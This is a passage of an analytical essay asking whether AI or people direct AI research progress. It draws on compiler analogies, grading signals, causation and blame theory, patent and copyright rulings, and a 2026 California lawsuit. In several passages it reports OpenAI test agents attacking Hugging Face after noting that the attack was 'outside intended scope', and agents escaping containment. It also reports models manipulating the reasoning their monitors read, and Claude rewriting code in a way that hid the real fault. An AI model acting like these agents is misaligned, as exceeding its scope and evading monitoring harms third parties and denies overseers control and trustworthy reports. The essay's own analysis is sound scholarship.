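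Anthropic replies by citing Edison's saying that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. It argues that AI is automating the perspiration, and that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. Clark grants that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but doubts that it needs to. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time choosing directions, and each would steer far more work than before.

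This is a good reply to someone who doubts that AI can speed up research, but it doesn't settle who directs the research. Edison's percentages describe effort, which is a poor measure of importance. A navigator may do 1% of the labour on a ship, but if she sets the wrong course, a faster engine only brings the ship to the wrong port sooner. If choosing directions takes one hour of research in every hundred, and AI makes the other ninety-nine instantaneous, research goes a hundred times faster, but a person still chooses every direction.

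Anthropic also suggests that taste may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. Models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles, and later became good at both. Anthropic's first tests of research judgement also show improvement. Patel can add that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. But mathematicians had posed that problem long before, and Patel himself quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics.

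AI's success with jokes may not be a good precedent either. People can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, but a lab may need months and a lot of compute to find out whether a line of research was worth starting. AI therefore gets much less feedback about which research is worth starting, though it may still acquire taste in research.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that someone has to define a metric before AI can improve on it. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research has plenty of good metrics. A lab can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. It could even test whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. These metrics would give an automated researcher solid targets, though a person, Patel,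 proposed them.

### Compilers write code too

Compilers turn people's programs into enormous amounts of machine code, and nobody credits them with writing the software. The programmer George Hotz argues in *ai coding* (2025) that a coding model is a kind of compiler. The prompt is the code and the model compiles it, so "you are still doing the coding", in a different language.

An agent selects among methods, while an ordinary compiler, roughly speaking, applies a fixed set of transformations. But *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) contrasts ordinary compilers with superoptimizers, which search through possible programs for a better one. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken built one called STOKE, described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), that explores programs at random, guided by a score for correctness and speed. Its programs matched or beat the output of gcc, a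 standard compiler, at its highest settings, and in some cases matched or beat code that experts had written by hand.

Superoptimizers have even improved compilers. According to *Souper* (2017), the superoptimizer of that name found about 7,900 distinct optimizations while building LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and LLVM could not have made many of them on its own. Developers at LLVM and Microsoft then added some of Souper's suggestions to their compilers. Souper found new ways to improve the software used to build other software, but it was still a tool, so selecting among methods isn't enough for authorship.

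A better distinction is that a superoptimizer may change how a program works but not what it does, while a language model may change both. The superoptimizer Souper checks that each replacement is equivalent to the original code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to add error handling to a function. The model might catch exceptions, check the inputs, return error codes or write to a log. These programs behave differently, and the person who made the request didn't choose between them. Hotz complains that English is too imprecise for programming, but this weakens his own conclusion, because if the prompt doesn't settle what the program does, the person who wrote it hasn't done all the coding.

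The comparison therefore fits some tasks better than others. When Anthropic asks Claude to make training code faster without failing the correctness checks, Claude is doing a superoptimizer's job. But when an engineer gives Claude a vague problem, Claude also decides part of the goal, and so does a small share of the directing.

Not every such decision looks like authorship, though. Trail of Bits describes a developer whose plagiarism detector crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but left the program with no output. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalization. Claude's change determined what the program did without serving anyone's aim.

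### A growing cause or an author

The argument can support either of two conclusions, which need different premises. The weaker one is that AI is a growing cause of AI progress, and the stronger one is that AI is the author of that progress, directing the work as well as doing it.

| Premise | For "AI is a growing cause" | For "AI is the author" |
|---|---|---|
| People no longer supply the method | Not needed | Needed, but not enough |
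| Most progress is incremental | Enough that a good part of it is | Needed, unless AI also makes the breakthroughs |
| The human share keeps shrinking | Needed | Needed, and the choice of goals must shrink too |
| Each gain makes the next one easier | Not needed | Not needed |

The weaker conclusion, that AI is a growing cause of progress, requires only that AI do more and more work that would otherwise have been done later or not at all. AI wouldn't have to supply the methods, since a faster chip also causes progress without supplying any. It would be a growing cause even if its help grew steadily and never compounded.

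Compounding gains don't support the stronger conclusion either, since gains can compound in a lab where people choose every project. To support that conclusion, the list would need another premise, either that AI chooses the aims or that it no longer matters much who does. The premise that people supply the goal but no longer the method counts against the stronger conclusion, because it leaves the goal with people.

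Ball imagines AI authorship as a Bugatti that teaches itself to fly. The people at the wheel can explain what the car did, but they didn't do the work, and the car built the joystick they now steer with. The car then starts choosing its own projects, telling a bystander that it is pursuing a new line of engineering that could let it travel underwater.

Ball offers this as one possible future. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), he discusses a real case, OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-5.3-Codex helped to engineer itself. In the passage he quotes, OpenAI makes a more modest claim, that Codex was accelerating research projects across the company that had taken months or years.

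## The case that AI only speeds up work that people direct

OpenAI's wording about Codex fits the view that AI speeds up research while people still run it. In September 2026, the company wrote that people still choose what it researches, which ideas and findings deserve more work, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development". Researchers also steer agents during tasks. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

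OpenAI expects this arrangement to change. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that coming systems will probably "increasingly drive their own development", and that the hard part will be keeping people involved. But OpenAI has softened its plans. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, the company set out in autumn 2025 to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki and the chief executive, Sam Altman, now say that by then AI may do a significant fraction of the research "in tandem with our own researchers".

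In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the engineer Eric Drexler describes researchers combining many specialised tools, each of which makes part of their work easier, and rejects the older picture of one machine rewriting its own mind. Researchers once had to work out by hand the gradients for every family of models, the derivatives that tell a training run how to adjust each parameter. A program called Theano automated the calculus, and far more people could then build neural networks. Other tools now tune settings, search for architectures and write code for chips. Many of them are AI systems that the same research improves, so Drexler calls the process "human-mediated feedback".

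Drexler only partly supports the case for human direction, though. He thinks AI already improves recursively in this piecemeal way, and he expects it to automate research tasks comprehensively. He also points out that coordinating the tools is another task. If AI takes that over, people could lose control of the research even if no single machine rewrites itself.

### Without a human decision there is no run

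The simplest argument for human direction is that a frontier model has no successor unless people decide to train one. Someone has to approve the plan for the training run and commit the chips.

Human decisions also affect what the successor is good at. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that, but it prioritizes automating AI research and alignment work. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that a lab's leaders will always have to decide who gets compute and which bets to make. He doubts that any lab would give AI billions of dollars of compute to run experiments from end to end.

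But a decision can be necessary for work without directing it. A power company could stop the research at a data centre by cutting off its electricity, yet nobody thinks the company directs AI research. A patron who commissions a novel and sets only the deadline makes the book possible, but the novelist decides what is in it. A human decision directs a training run to the extent that it determines what the run is for.

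Clark thinks AI research may need no people by the end of 2028. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that people would then be able to tell a system to "Make a better version of yourself" and leave it to do so autonomously. If he is right, the counterfactual argument would still hold, because nothing would happen without a person's order, but that person would have chosen almost nothing.

Starting a run also doesn't determine everything that happens during it. OpenAI's agents were working on a test when they attacked Hugging Face. In a later column in the same series, Axios quotes one agent's reasoning, which described the attack as "outside intended scope" but gave two reasons for continuing: the task seemed impossible, and other agents were doing the same. The attack depended on a human decision to run the test, but no person chose to attack Hugging Face.

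### Every loop needs a standard of "better"

A stronger argument is that people who choose the grading signal for an improvement loop decide what it improves, even if they never touch the code. The loop produces variations and keeps the better ones, so it needs a way to identify which ones are better. Chen and colleagues call every such loop "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment", and they think the loop can be only as good as the substitute.

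In Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, AI agents searched for better methods, but people decided how to measure success. The researchers measured the gap between a strong model that does only as well as its weak supervisor and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two people closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while a group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents could tell which experiments had worked because people had given them this measure. However, it did not account for whether a method would carry over to other models, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. If the researchers had included this in the measure, the agents might have ended up with a different method.

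The system being improved could supply the signal itself, through its confidence in its own answers, but Chen and colleagues rank that signal as the least reliable. A loop that rewards confidence most strongly reinforces the mistakes the model is surest of. Proof checkers rank highest because they never accept a false proof. Test suites come next, though they miss any fault they don't test for, followed by AI judges, which make mistakes that other models can learn to exploit.

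Even a perfect checker can only grade answers to a question that somebody has asked. It can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Potarazu, 2026) observes that a machine can get better at a task without any independent understanding of what "better" means.

The hardest case for this argument to explain is A-Evolve-Training, a system that Chen and colleagues also describe. Over several weeks, it ran all the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

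Partway through, the system's own development score began reaching new highs while its performance on the outside measure stayed the same. The system detected this and began to count a high development score against a candidate. So AI can correct a bad grading signal. But the system found the fault by comparing that signal with a second one, and people had chosen the second signal, the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

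The argument is weaker when applied to improvement in general. Natural selection produced eyes and wings by a standard that nobody chose, and an AI that had to earn money for its own compute would face a similar standard. The choice of standard can also pass to AI gradually. Chen and colleagues found several lines of work in 2026 in which the grader improves along with the model, and some systems now write their own scoring rubrics. If people ask for "a more useful model" but AI writes every test of usefulness, AI decides most of what "useful" means.

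### Loops that repeat themselves

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a fully closed loop to a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. He expects something similar when AI agents choose their own tasks, because they all run on the same training and their choices converge without varied input.

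Variety can disappear when one model learns from another's solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem in three ways and uses the rarest one 10% of the time. If the next model learns only from twenty of these solutions, there is a 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, chance that none of them uses the rarest method, leaving the next model no example to learn it from. Each further round can lose another method and adds no source of new ones. Chen and colleagues cite a well-known finding by Shumailov and colleagues that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare cases in this way.

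Models also start to repeat themselves without any training. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get them to add new information again.

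Salvaggio's claim is too strong for some closed loops. AlphaZero played only against itself and became far better than any human at Go. The rules reliably determined who won each game, and its play kept producing new positions as it improved. Labs don't run pure closed loops, since their models also learn from experiments, tests and users. Chen and colleagues conclude that a loop needs some outside information, but nobody knows how little would be enough. That information needn't come from a person. An agent can also get it by running an experiment whose result differs from what it predicted. So the danger of repetition is a reason to let in outside information, which doesn't by itself require keeping people in charge.

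People matter more when nothing can check the work automatically. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in code and mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. He accepts that the resulting abilities are real but doesn't think they show that models are improving in the other ways that research requires. Pachocki, who is much more optimistic about AI research, also says that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure.

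Open-ended research has no known answer to check results against, so researchers have to decide which hypotheses to pursue, what evidence would settle them, and when to give up and start again. Even in model training, Lambert says, the best researchers make many ideas work together, whereas agents are good at raising one score at a time, and a higher score may not make the model more useful to users. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly found that agents did all the engineering for two research questions but made little progress on the questions themselves. Skill at checkable tasks may still carry over to open-ended ones as models improve, but benchmark scores can't show that it has.

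### Whose self improves?

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. When an engineer gives Claude a task, an instance of the model starts, works for minutes or hours, and ends. Many other instances may be running at the same time. The work typically doesn't change the model's parameters, so the next instance starts from the same place unless it can read notes that an earlier one left. The successor model comes from a different training run, with different data and rewards and perhaps a different architecture.

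When an AI instance helps train a better model, it's hard to find anything that improves itself. The instance is much like a teacher whose pupil surpasses her, which doesn't make the teacher any better at the subject. The instance has also usually ended long before the new model exists.

We usually expect an author to carry an aim through a project and remember why earlier drafts were rejected. At a lab, much of that continuity comes from the staff and their plans. Chen and colleagues report a problem that one group of researchers calls "scientific amnesia", in which a system's behaviour improves from one research campaign to the next but the system accumulates no knowledge of method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their survey cannot record whether a series of improvements belongs to one continuously developing system, because they know of no way to measure this.

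AI could still be the author of its own progress even if no single instance lasted. Many masons worked on cathedrals they didn't live to see finished, and agents can likewise leave code, data and records of failed experiments for later agents to use. As those records improve, the lack of continuity matters less. Even if no continuing AI directs the research, that doesn't mean people do, because the research could be drifting without anyone directing it.

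### Approving work that nobody can check

Suppose an agent proposes a change to the training data, with a two-page summary, and an engineer approves it after a minute. If she could not have recognised a bad proposal, her approval had the same effect as a rule that approved everything. She has the authority to direct the work but isn't using it to choose anything. Critics of the human-direction view can argue that more and more human decisions will be like this.

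Signs of the problem have already appeared. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much evidence that, according to Axios, they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis. OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring the reasoning they write out as they work, but Pachocki says the company can rely on this less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

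People can direct work that they don't perform and couldn't check, as ministers and executives do. A transport minister can't verify the load calculations for a bridge, but we still say that she decided to build it. Anthropic expects a similar arrangement with AI, in which employees will each "sit atop a pyramid of agents".

We say that a mayor directs the building of a bridge because she chose it over a tunnel, with a fair idea of what each would cost and do. Engineers from outside her department checked the calculations. If the bridge has to close after a year, she will hear about it from angry drivers, and she can replace the people responsible. But if her officials offer her only one option, write the only assessment of it, and later report to her on how well it is working, they are making the decision, even though she still signs the papers.

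People can direct work without understanding how others do it, as long as they have real options and an independent way to check the results. A manager who asks agents to make a program run twice as fast can time the program, but one who asks for a more honest model may have to rely on tests that AI helped write and answers that AI graded. That puts her closer to the position of a minister with only one source of advice.

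Second opinions are also harder to get from AI. The minister can consult an engineer who trained elsewhere and has no stake in the project. Another instance of the same model is likely to have the same blind spots, for the same reason that a model is a poor judge of its own answers. A person, a model from another company or a real-world measurement is a better check.

Lambert thinks a researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but that only some people can get more out of thirty or forty, and few could think of 300 tasks for agents every day. He offers this as a reason why progress won't explode, but it also affects who directs the work. Someone who has 300 agents and can't think of enough tasks must either leave many of them idle or let them find their own. Executives with too much to direct appoint managers, who then choose many of the smaller aims. If the managers are also agents,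 the person at the top may still set the overall aim but no longer make most of the decisions about how to pursue it.

### If "self" only means feedback

Defenders of the term can say that the question about the self misunderstands it. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind use "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. A process such as a bank run can do that without having a self.

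So AI's lack of a self is not an objection to recursive self-improvement in their sense, because short-lived instances can contribute improvements to a successor whether or not they share an identity with it. It is still an objection to picturing a single AI working on its own progress as a novelist works on a book, but few of the people who expect AI to automate research need that picture.

The counterfactual argument doesn't involve a self, so the structural reading doesn't affect it. But the argument still applies equally to a detailed research plan and a one-line order.

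The grading-signal argument holds up best, because the structural definition of Genewein and colleagues requires the feedback to produce better AI, and something has to determine what counts as better. As long as people choose that standard, and can tell when it has gone wrong and change it, they can direct a process that feeds back into itself, even if they do little of the work. By the same reasoning, if AI came to choose and revise the standard, AI would be directing the process, even if a person still had to start each run.

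## How causation and accountability can be shared between people and AI

In today's labs, neither people nor AI fully controls what counts as "better". A third view of AI progress is that the whole laboratory produces it, including its people, models, graders and machines. On this view, authorship comes in degrees, and AI can have more of it in one sense than in another. AI might cause a large part of the progress, direct little of it and be accountable for none of it. Burtsev also treats the whole research operation as the unit of analysis.

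The view that people and AI produce progress together is perhaps too easy to accept, because it would be just as true of a lab where AI did almost nothing. It needs a way to tell how much each contributed and who is accountable for the result. Philosophers and lawyers have long worked on both problems, mostly using cases of arson, voting and poisoning.

### Causes that something else could have replaced

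Courts most often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this but-for test is appealing because it isolates whether the act made a difference. It works well for some lab decisions. For example, if a training run can't start without an executive's approval, the approval is a cause of the run.

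The but-for test fails when causes are redundant. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest that burns after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, when either would have been enough. By the but-for test, neither caused the fire. Similarly, if any one agent were removed from a lab with plenty of them, another would do its work, so by this test no agent caused anything.

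It also fails when one cause produces an effect before another cause can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl kept the counterfactual idea but allowed other circumstances to vary. They describe a case with variables (whether lightning struck, whether the arsonist dropped a match, whether the forest burned) and equations that show how some variables depend on others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would have depended on the event under some permitted change to the other variables. The fire depends on the lightning if we suppose that the arsonist never dropped the match, so the lightning is a cause, and the match is a cause by the same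 argument.

A restriction on these changes keeps Billy's throw from counting as a cause. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on his throw. But the account also requires the bottle to break when we hold the steps between his throw and the breaking as they really were. His rock never hit an intact bottle, so if Suzy doesn't throw and we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole. This works only if the model includes a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. A model with just the two throws and the broken bottle counts both throws as causes. In a codebase, the change history can supply this variable because it shows whose code went in.

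### A score for each cause

So far, an event has either been a cause or not, but Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* also measures how responsible each cause is. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr. B wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference. Five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before a remaining vote for him became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1.

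Suppose a project at a lab goes ahead only if at least one of ten agents produces working code and a manager approves. All ten produce working code, and she approves. The project already depends on her approval, so she scores 1. It would depend on a particular agent only if the other nine had failed, so *k* is 9 and each agent scores 1/10. But we could describe the same lab with a single variable for whether its AI system produced working code. Changing that variable would stop the project, so the AI system scores 1, the same as the manager.

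Labs would seldom want ten agents to do the same job. More often, one agent writes the code and the other nine are available to replace it. The nine replacements then resemble Billy and score 0, because none of their work went into the project. The agent that wrote the code scores 1 if we can imagine that it failed and the others still did nothing. If that seems far-fetched, because the lab would have reassigned the task at once, we have to suppose that all nine were unavailable, and the agent scores 1/10. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in Suzy's score, which is either 1 or 1/2.

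| The lab | Each manager | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents all produce working code, and one manager approves | 1 | 1/10 for each agent |
| The same lab, with the agents counted as one system | 1 | 1 |
| One agent writes the code and nine could replace it | 1 | 1/10 or 1 for the writer, 0 for the others |
| One AI system writes the code, three managers approve, and one approval would be enough | 1/3 | 1 |

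These scores can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. The scores of the six voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6, and those of the manager and the AI system add up to 2. When two causes are both necessary, asking what percentage each contributed makes no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Percentages need a different kind of measurement, such as how much longer the work would have taken without AI.

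Halpern admits that the formula is naive and considers others. One halves the score for every change required, which would cut each of the ten agents' scores from 1/10 to 1/512. He cites some evidence that people's judgments of responsibility roughly match the original formula, and later evidence that people also consider how many different ways a cause could have become decisive.

The formula measures how hard it would have been to do without a cause. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can use it to check a system's fault tolerance, since a component that scores 1 can bring the system down by itself. If a lab keeps adding agents until it can do without any one of them, its AI becomes more dependable and each agent becomes, by this measure, less responsible. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the work, so an agent with a brilliant solution scores 1/10 if nine others found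 solutions that would also have done the job.

The manager's score has a similar weakness. She scores 1 whether she spent a month planning the project or approved it without reading the proposal. The formula can therefore show whose contribution the lab could have done without, but not who directed the work.

### What counts as one AI

Whether AI scores 1 or 1/10 depends on how we count, and Halpern shows that the same problem arises without AI. Suppose one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both support Mr. B. If each must cast all their votes for one candidate, the first voter decides the election alone and the second scores 0. If they may split their votes but cast them exactly as before, the second scores 1/2, because those three votes would have been decisive if the first voter had split four and four.

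Halpern doesn't think there is always a right model, and he counts this in the theory's favour because it helps people see what they are arguing about. One person may think AI barely matters because any agent is replaceable, while another thinks the lab would stop without AI. They may agree about every event in the lab and still disagree because they have chosen different variables.

Some ways of counting AI systems suit a given purpose better than others. Ten instances of Claude run on the same parameters, and a lab that loses access to the model loses all ten at once, so it seems more sensible to count them as one system when asking what drives progress. Ten agents built on models from ten companies would be more like ten independent systems. But if one instance deletes a database, investigators should count instances separately, because they need to know which one did it and what instructions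 it had.

The lab's programmers might also have been able to replace the AI system, in which case its score depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Suppose they would have needed three months to write what the agents wrote in a day. If the outcome is working code by Friday, nothing could have replaced the AI system, so it scores 1. If the outcome is working code by the end of the year, the programmers could have replaced it, so it may score only 1/2. AI can therefore be necessary for fast progress even when people could have made the same progress more slowly without it.

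Some things are necessary for an event but hardly seem to be causes of it. A forest can't burn without oxygen, but nobody blames a fire on oxygen. To deal with this, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are and ignore any counterfactual that requires a less normal situation than the real one. How normal a situation is depends on how often such things happen, on moral rules and on conventions.

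AI could get less credit for research as labs come to depend on it more, because people may look for the cause of a success in whatever was unusual about it. In 2023, a model writing most of a lab's training code would have been the most remarkable thing about the project. Now agents write most of the code at some labs and their work is becoming routine, so people may instead attribute a success to something like a researcher's odd hunch.

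Normality also helps identify whose failure to act matters. If none of a hospital's hundred doctors treats a patient, then on Halpern's account only the doctor assigned to that patient is a cause of his staying ill, because doctors don't normally treat other doctors' patients. By the same reasoning, if none of a lab's hundreds of employees stops an experiment, only the engineer on duty to monitor it is a cause of its continuing. If the lab put nobody on duty, the failure that matters is the decision or oversight that left the experiment unwatched.

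### Whether an agent's choice breaks the chain

Anglo-American law holds people liable for a harm only if it would not have happened without them and they were also a "proximate" cause of it. Proximate cause is a vaguer idea, and courts and scholars disagree about whether it is a matter of fact or policy. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a later act can break the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. In Halpern's example of their rule, Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne is still a cause of the fire if Bob was careless too, but the law does not treat her as one if he acted maliciously.

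The rule seems to match how people think. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers draws on recent psychology experiments to argue that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, abnormality and choice, have a sound empirical basis.

If an agent's decision counted as a free and deliberate act, a lab could argue that the chain ended with its agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conditions that a later act has to meet. An agent can meet some of them without difficulty, since it acts after the lab does and its act makes a difference to the outcome. Three conditions are harder:

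- **The motive must not come from the defendant.** A lab trains its agents to score well and then gives them tasks that it scores. Hugging Face concluded that OpenAI's agents broke into its systems to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. If the agents had a motive, OpenAI had supplied the test that gave rise to it.
- **The later actor must be highly culpable, usually by intending the harm.** One of those agents wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, and carried on. From a human intruder, that would be strong evidence of deliberate wrongdoing. It is much less clear what an agent's written reasoning proves about intention, or whether an agent has intentions of the relevant kind.
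- **The later actor must be a responsible agent.** This excludes small children, people who are insane and people who are very drunk. Courts have no way to make an AI agent pay damages or serve a sentence, and no established doctrine treats it as a responsible agent.

The last condition is enough to defeat the lab's argument under current law, however sophisticated the agent's plan was. Similarly, a guard dog's owner can't escape liability by arguing that the dog chose whom to bite.

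If legislators ever made AI agents legally responsible for their actions, the companies that build them could try to shift some of the liability onto the agents by claiming that AI is an author. This might not work. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a later act doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent precisely because someone was likely to act that way. A lab that failed to contain its agents might therefore still be liable for what they did, because containment is meant to prevent such acts.

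The law also would not necessarily divide liability as neatly as a score might suggest. When two wrongdoers both contribute to a harm, each can be liable for all of it. Courts also commonly hold two people liable when either one's act would have been enough to cause the harm, because the but-for test would absurdly excuse them both. A large contribution by AI therefore need not reduce the company's liability.

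### The responsibility gap

A company's legal liability doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and know, or could know, what it will do. But a machine that learns from experience develops behaviour that nobody programmed. Matthias concluded that its maker can't predict what it will do and its operator can't fully control it, so blaming either of them would be unfair. The machine isn't an appropriate target for blame either.

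Most of today's agents don't change their parameters while they work, but the argument still applies to them. Training gave them dispositions that no one can read from their billions of parameters, and they act over many steps in situations their makers didn't foresee.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that this account leaves out the people around the machine. A self-driving car or a military robot pursues goals that people gave it, and those people supervise it and can stop or alter it if they dislike the results. Nyholm accepts that the machine exercises a kind of agency, but he thinks it does so in a collaboration that people direct. He therefore places responsibility with the people who supervise the collaboration and can change it.

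Nyholm's account suits an AI lab, where people set the tasks, watch the agents to some extent and decide how to train the next model. It is less convincing when people supervise little of the work. Anthropic's human reviewers, for example, see only about 50 of the transcripts its monitors flag each week. A reviewer can hardly be blamed for an act in a transcript she never received. But someone decided that 50 was enough, or let the number of agents grow without hiring more reviewers, and that person could have decided otherwise.

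Much of the disagreement is about how specific a prediction has to be. Nobody at a lab can foresee that a certain agent will attack a certain company on a certain night. A zookeeper can't foresee when a tiger will jump the fence either, but she knows that tigers jump, so we blame her if the fence is too low. Matthias is right that the people who build AI often can't predict its particular acts, but they may still be able to predict the kind of thing that will go wrong.

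Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what she believes before she acts. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

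Suppose a manager approves a code change that brings down a service. If she thought there was a 2% chance of this, her degree of blame is 0.02. But if the lab's records showed that one in four such changes had caused an outage, a lawyer could say that she should have known this, which would make her degree of blame 0.25. Halpern notes that different legal theories have looked at what a person actually believed, should have believed, and came to believe afterwards. If the standard is what she should have believed, a lab that doesn't study its agents' failures can't use its ignorance as an excuse.

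Chockler and Halpern's numbers are not moral verdicts, nor are they meant to be. Their definitions leave out a person's intentions and what else she could have done. A manager with ten minutes to review 5,000 lines may have had no good option, even though the release depended on her approval. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for failures of automated systems they had little control over. So the wrong person may be held responsible, or no one may be. Nyholm's emphasis on who can change the system helps here, because it shifts attention from the manager to whoever set her workload.

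### Papers, patents and copyright

By January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT, several papers and preprints had listed it as an author. *Nature* and *Science* soon ruled this out. Many medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which requires every author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A model can arguably meet the first two conditions. In 2023 the committee said journals shouldn't list chatbots as authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. It also told human authors to disclose how they had used AI.

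Accountability isn't enough for authorship either. A lab head who offers to answer for a paper but did none of the work doesn't meet the committee's conditions. So if agents carried out a study and wrote it up, and a person only started them and checked the result, a strict reader of the rules might conclude that the paper had no author.

Patent law can produce the same result. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In 2022, in *Thaler v. Vidal*, a US appeals court ruled against him because the Patent Act describes an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. It didn't have to decide whether DABUS had come up with the ideas. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in 2023.

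In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions to which a person and an AI system both contribute. The office used a test that courts apply to joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Under the replacement, the office treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and considers whether a person conceived the invention, which means having a definite and complete idea of it in mind.

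Patent law recognizes only people as inventors, which avoids having to weigh a person's contribution against a machine's but fits some cases badly. Suppose an agent finds a better way to train models overnight, and a researcher first learns of the idea when she reads its report the next morning. If she didn't conceive the invention and the agent can't be an inventor, nobody can patent it. Excluding machines makes practical sense because they don't need the incentive, but a rule about who may hold a right is little evidence of where the idea came from.

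Thaler also tried to register the copyright in an image, listing a system he called the Creativity Machine as its author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025. It pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only for human authors. For example, the length of protection usually depends on the author's lifespan, and an author's heirs can inherit certain rights. The court did not rule out copyright for people who create works with AI's help.

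In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them the authors of the output. Users can claim what they added, or the way they selected and arranged the material. This conflicts with George Hotz's view that someone who prompts a coding model is still doing the coding. If an engineer asks for error handling and accepts whatever Claude writes, she and her employer may have no copyright in that code, but customers can still complain to the employer if it fails.

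The rules on credit can leave an idea without a credited inventor or author. A patent office can refuse an application, or a journal can reject a paper, and the idea may still be useful to everyone. But when there is harm, someone suffers whether or not the law finds anyone responsible.

### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as a science fiction fantasy. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

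In the state's account, the causes of the attack are mostly company decisions. The state alleges that OpenAI removed or left out safeguards that it includes in its public models, kept testing despite evidence that it couldn't contain the models, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, *Wall Street Journal*). The agents carried out the attack, but the state treats them as a hazard that OpenAI created, much like the petrol that Anne spilled.

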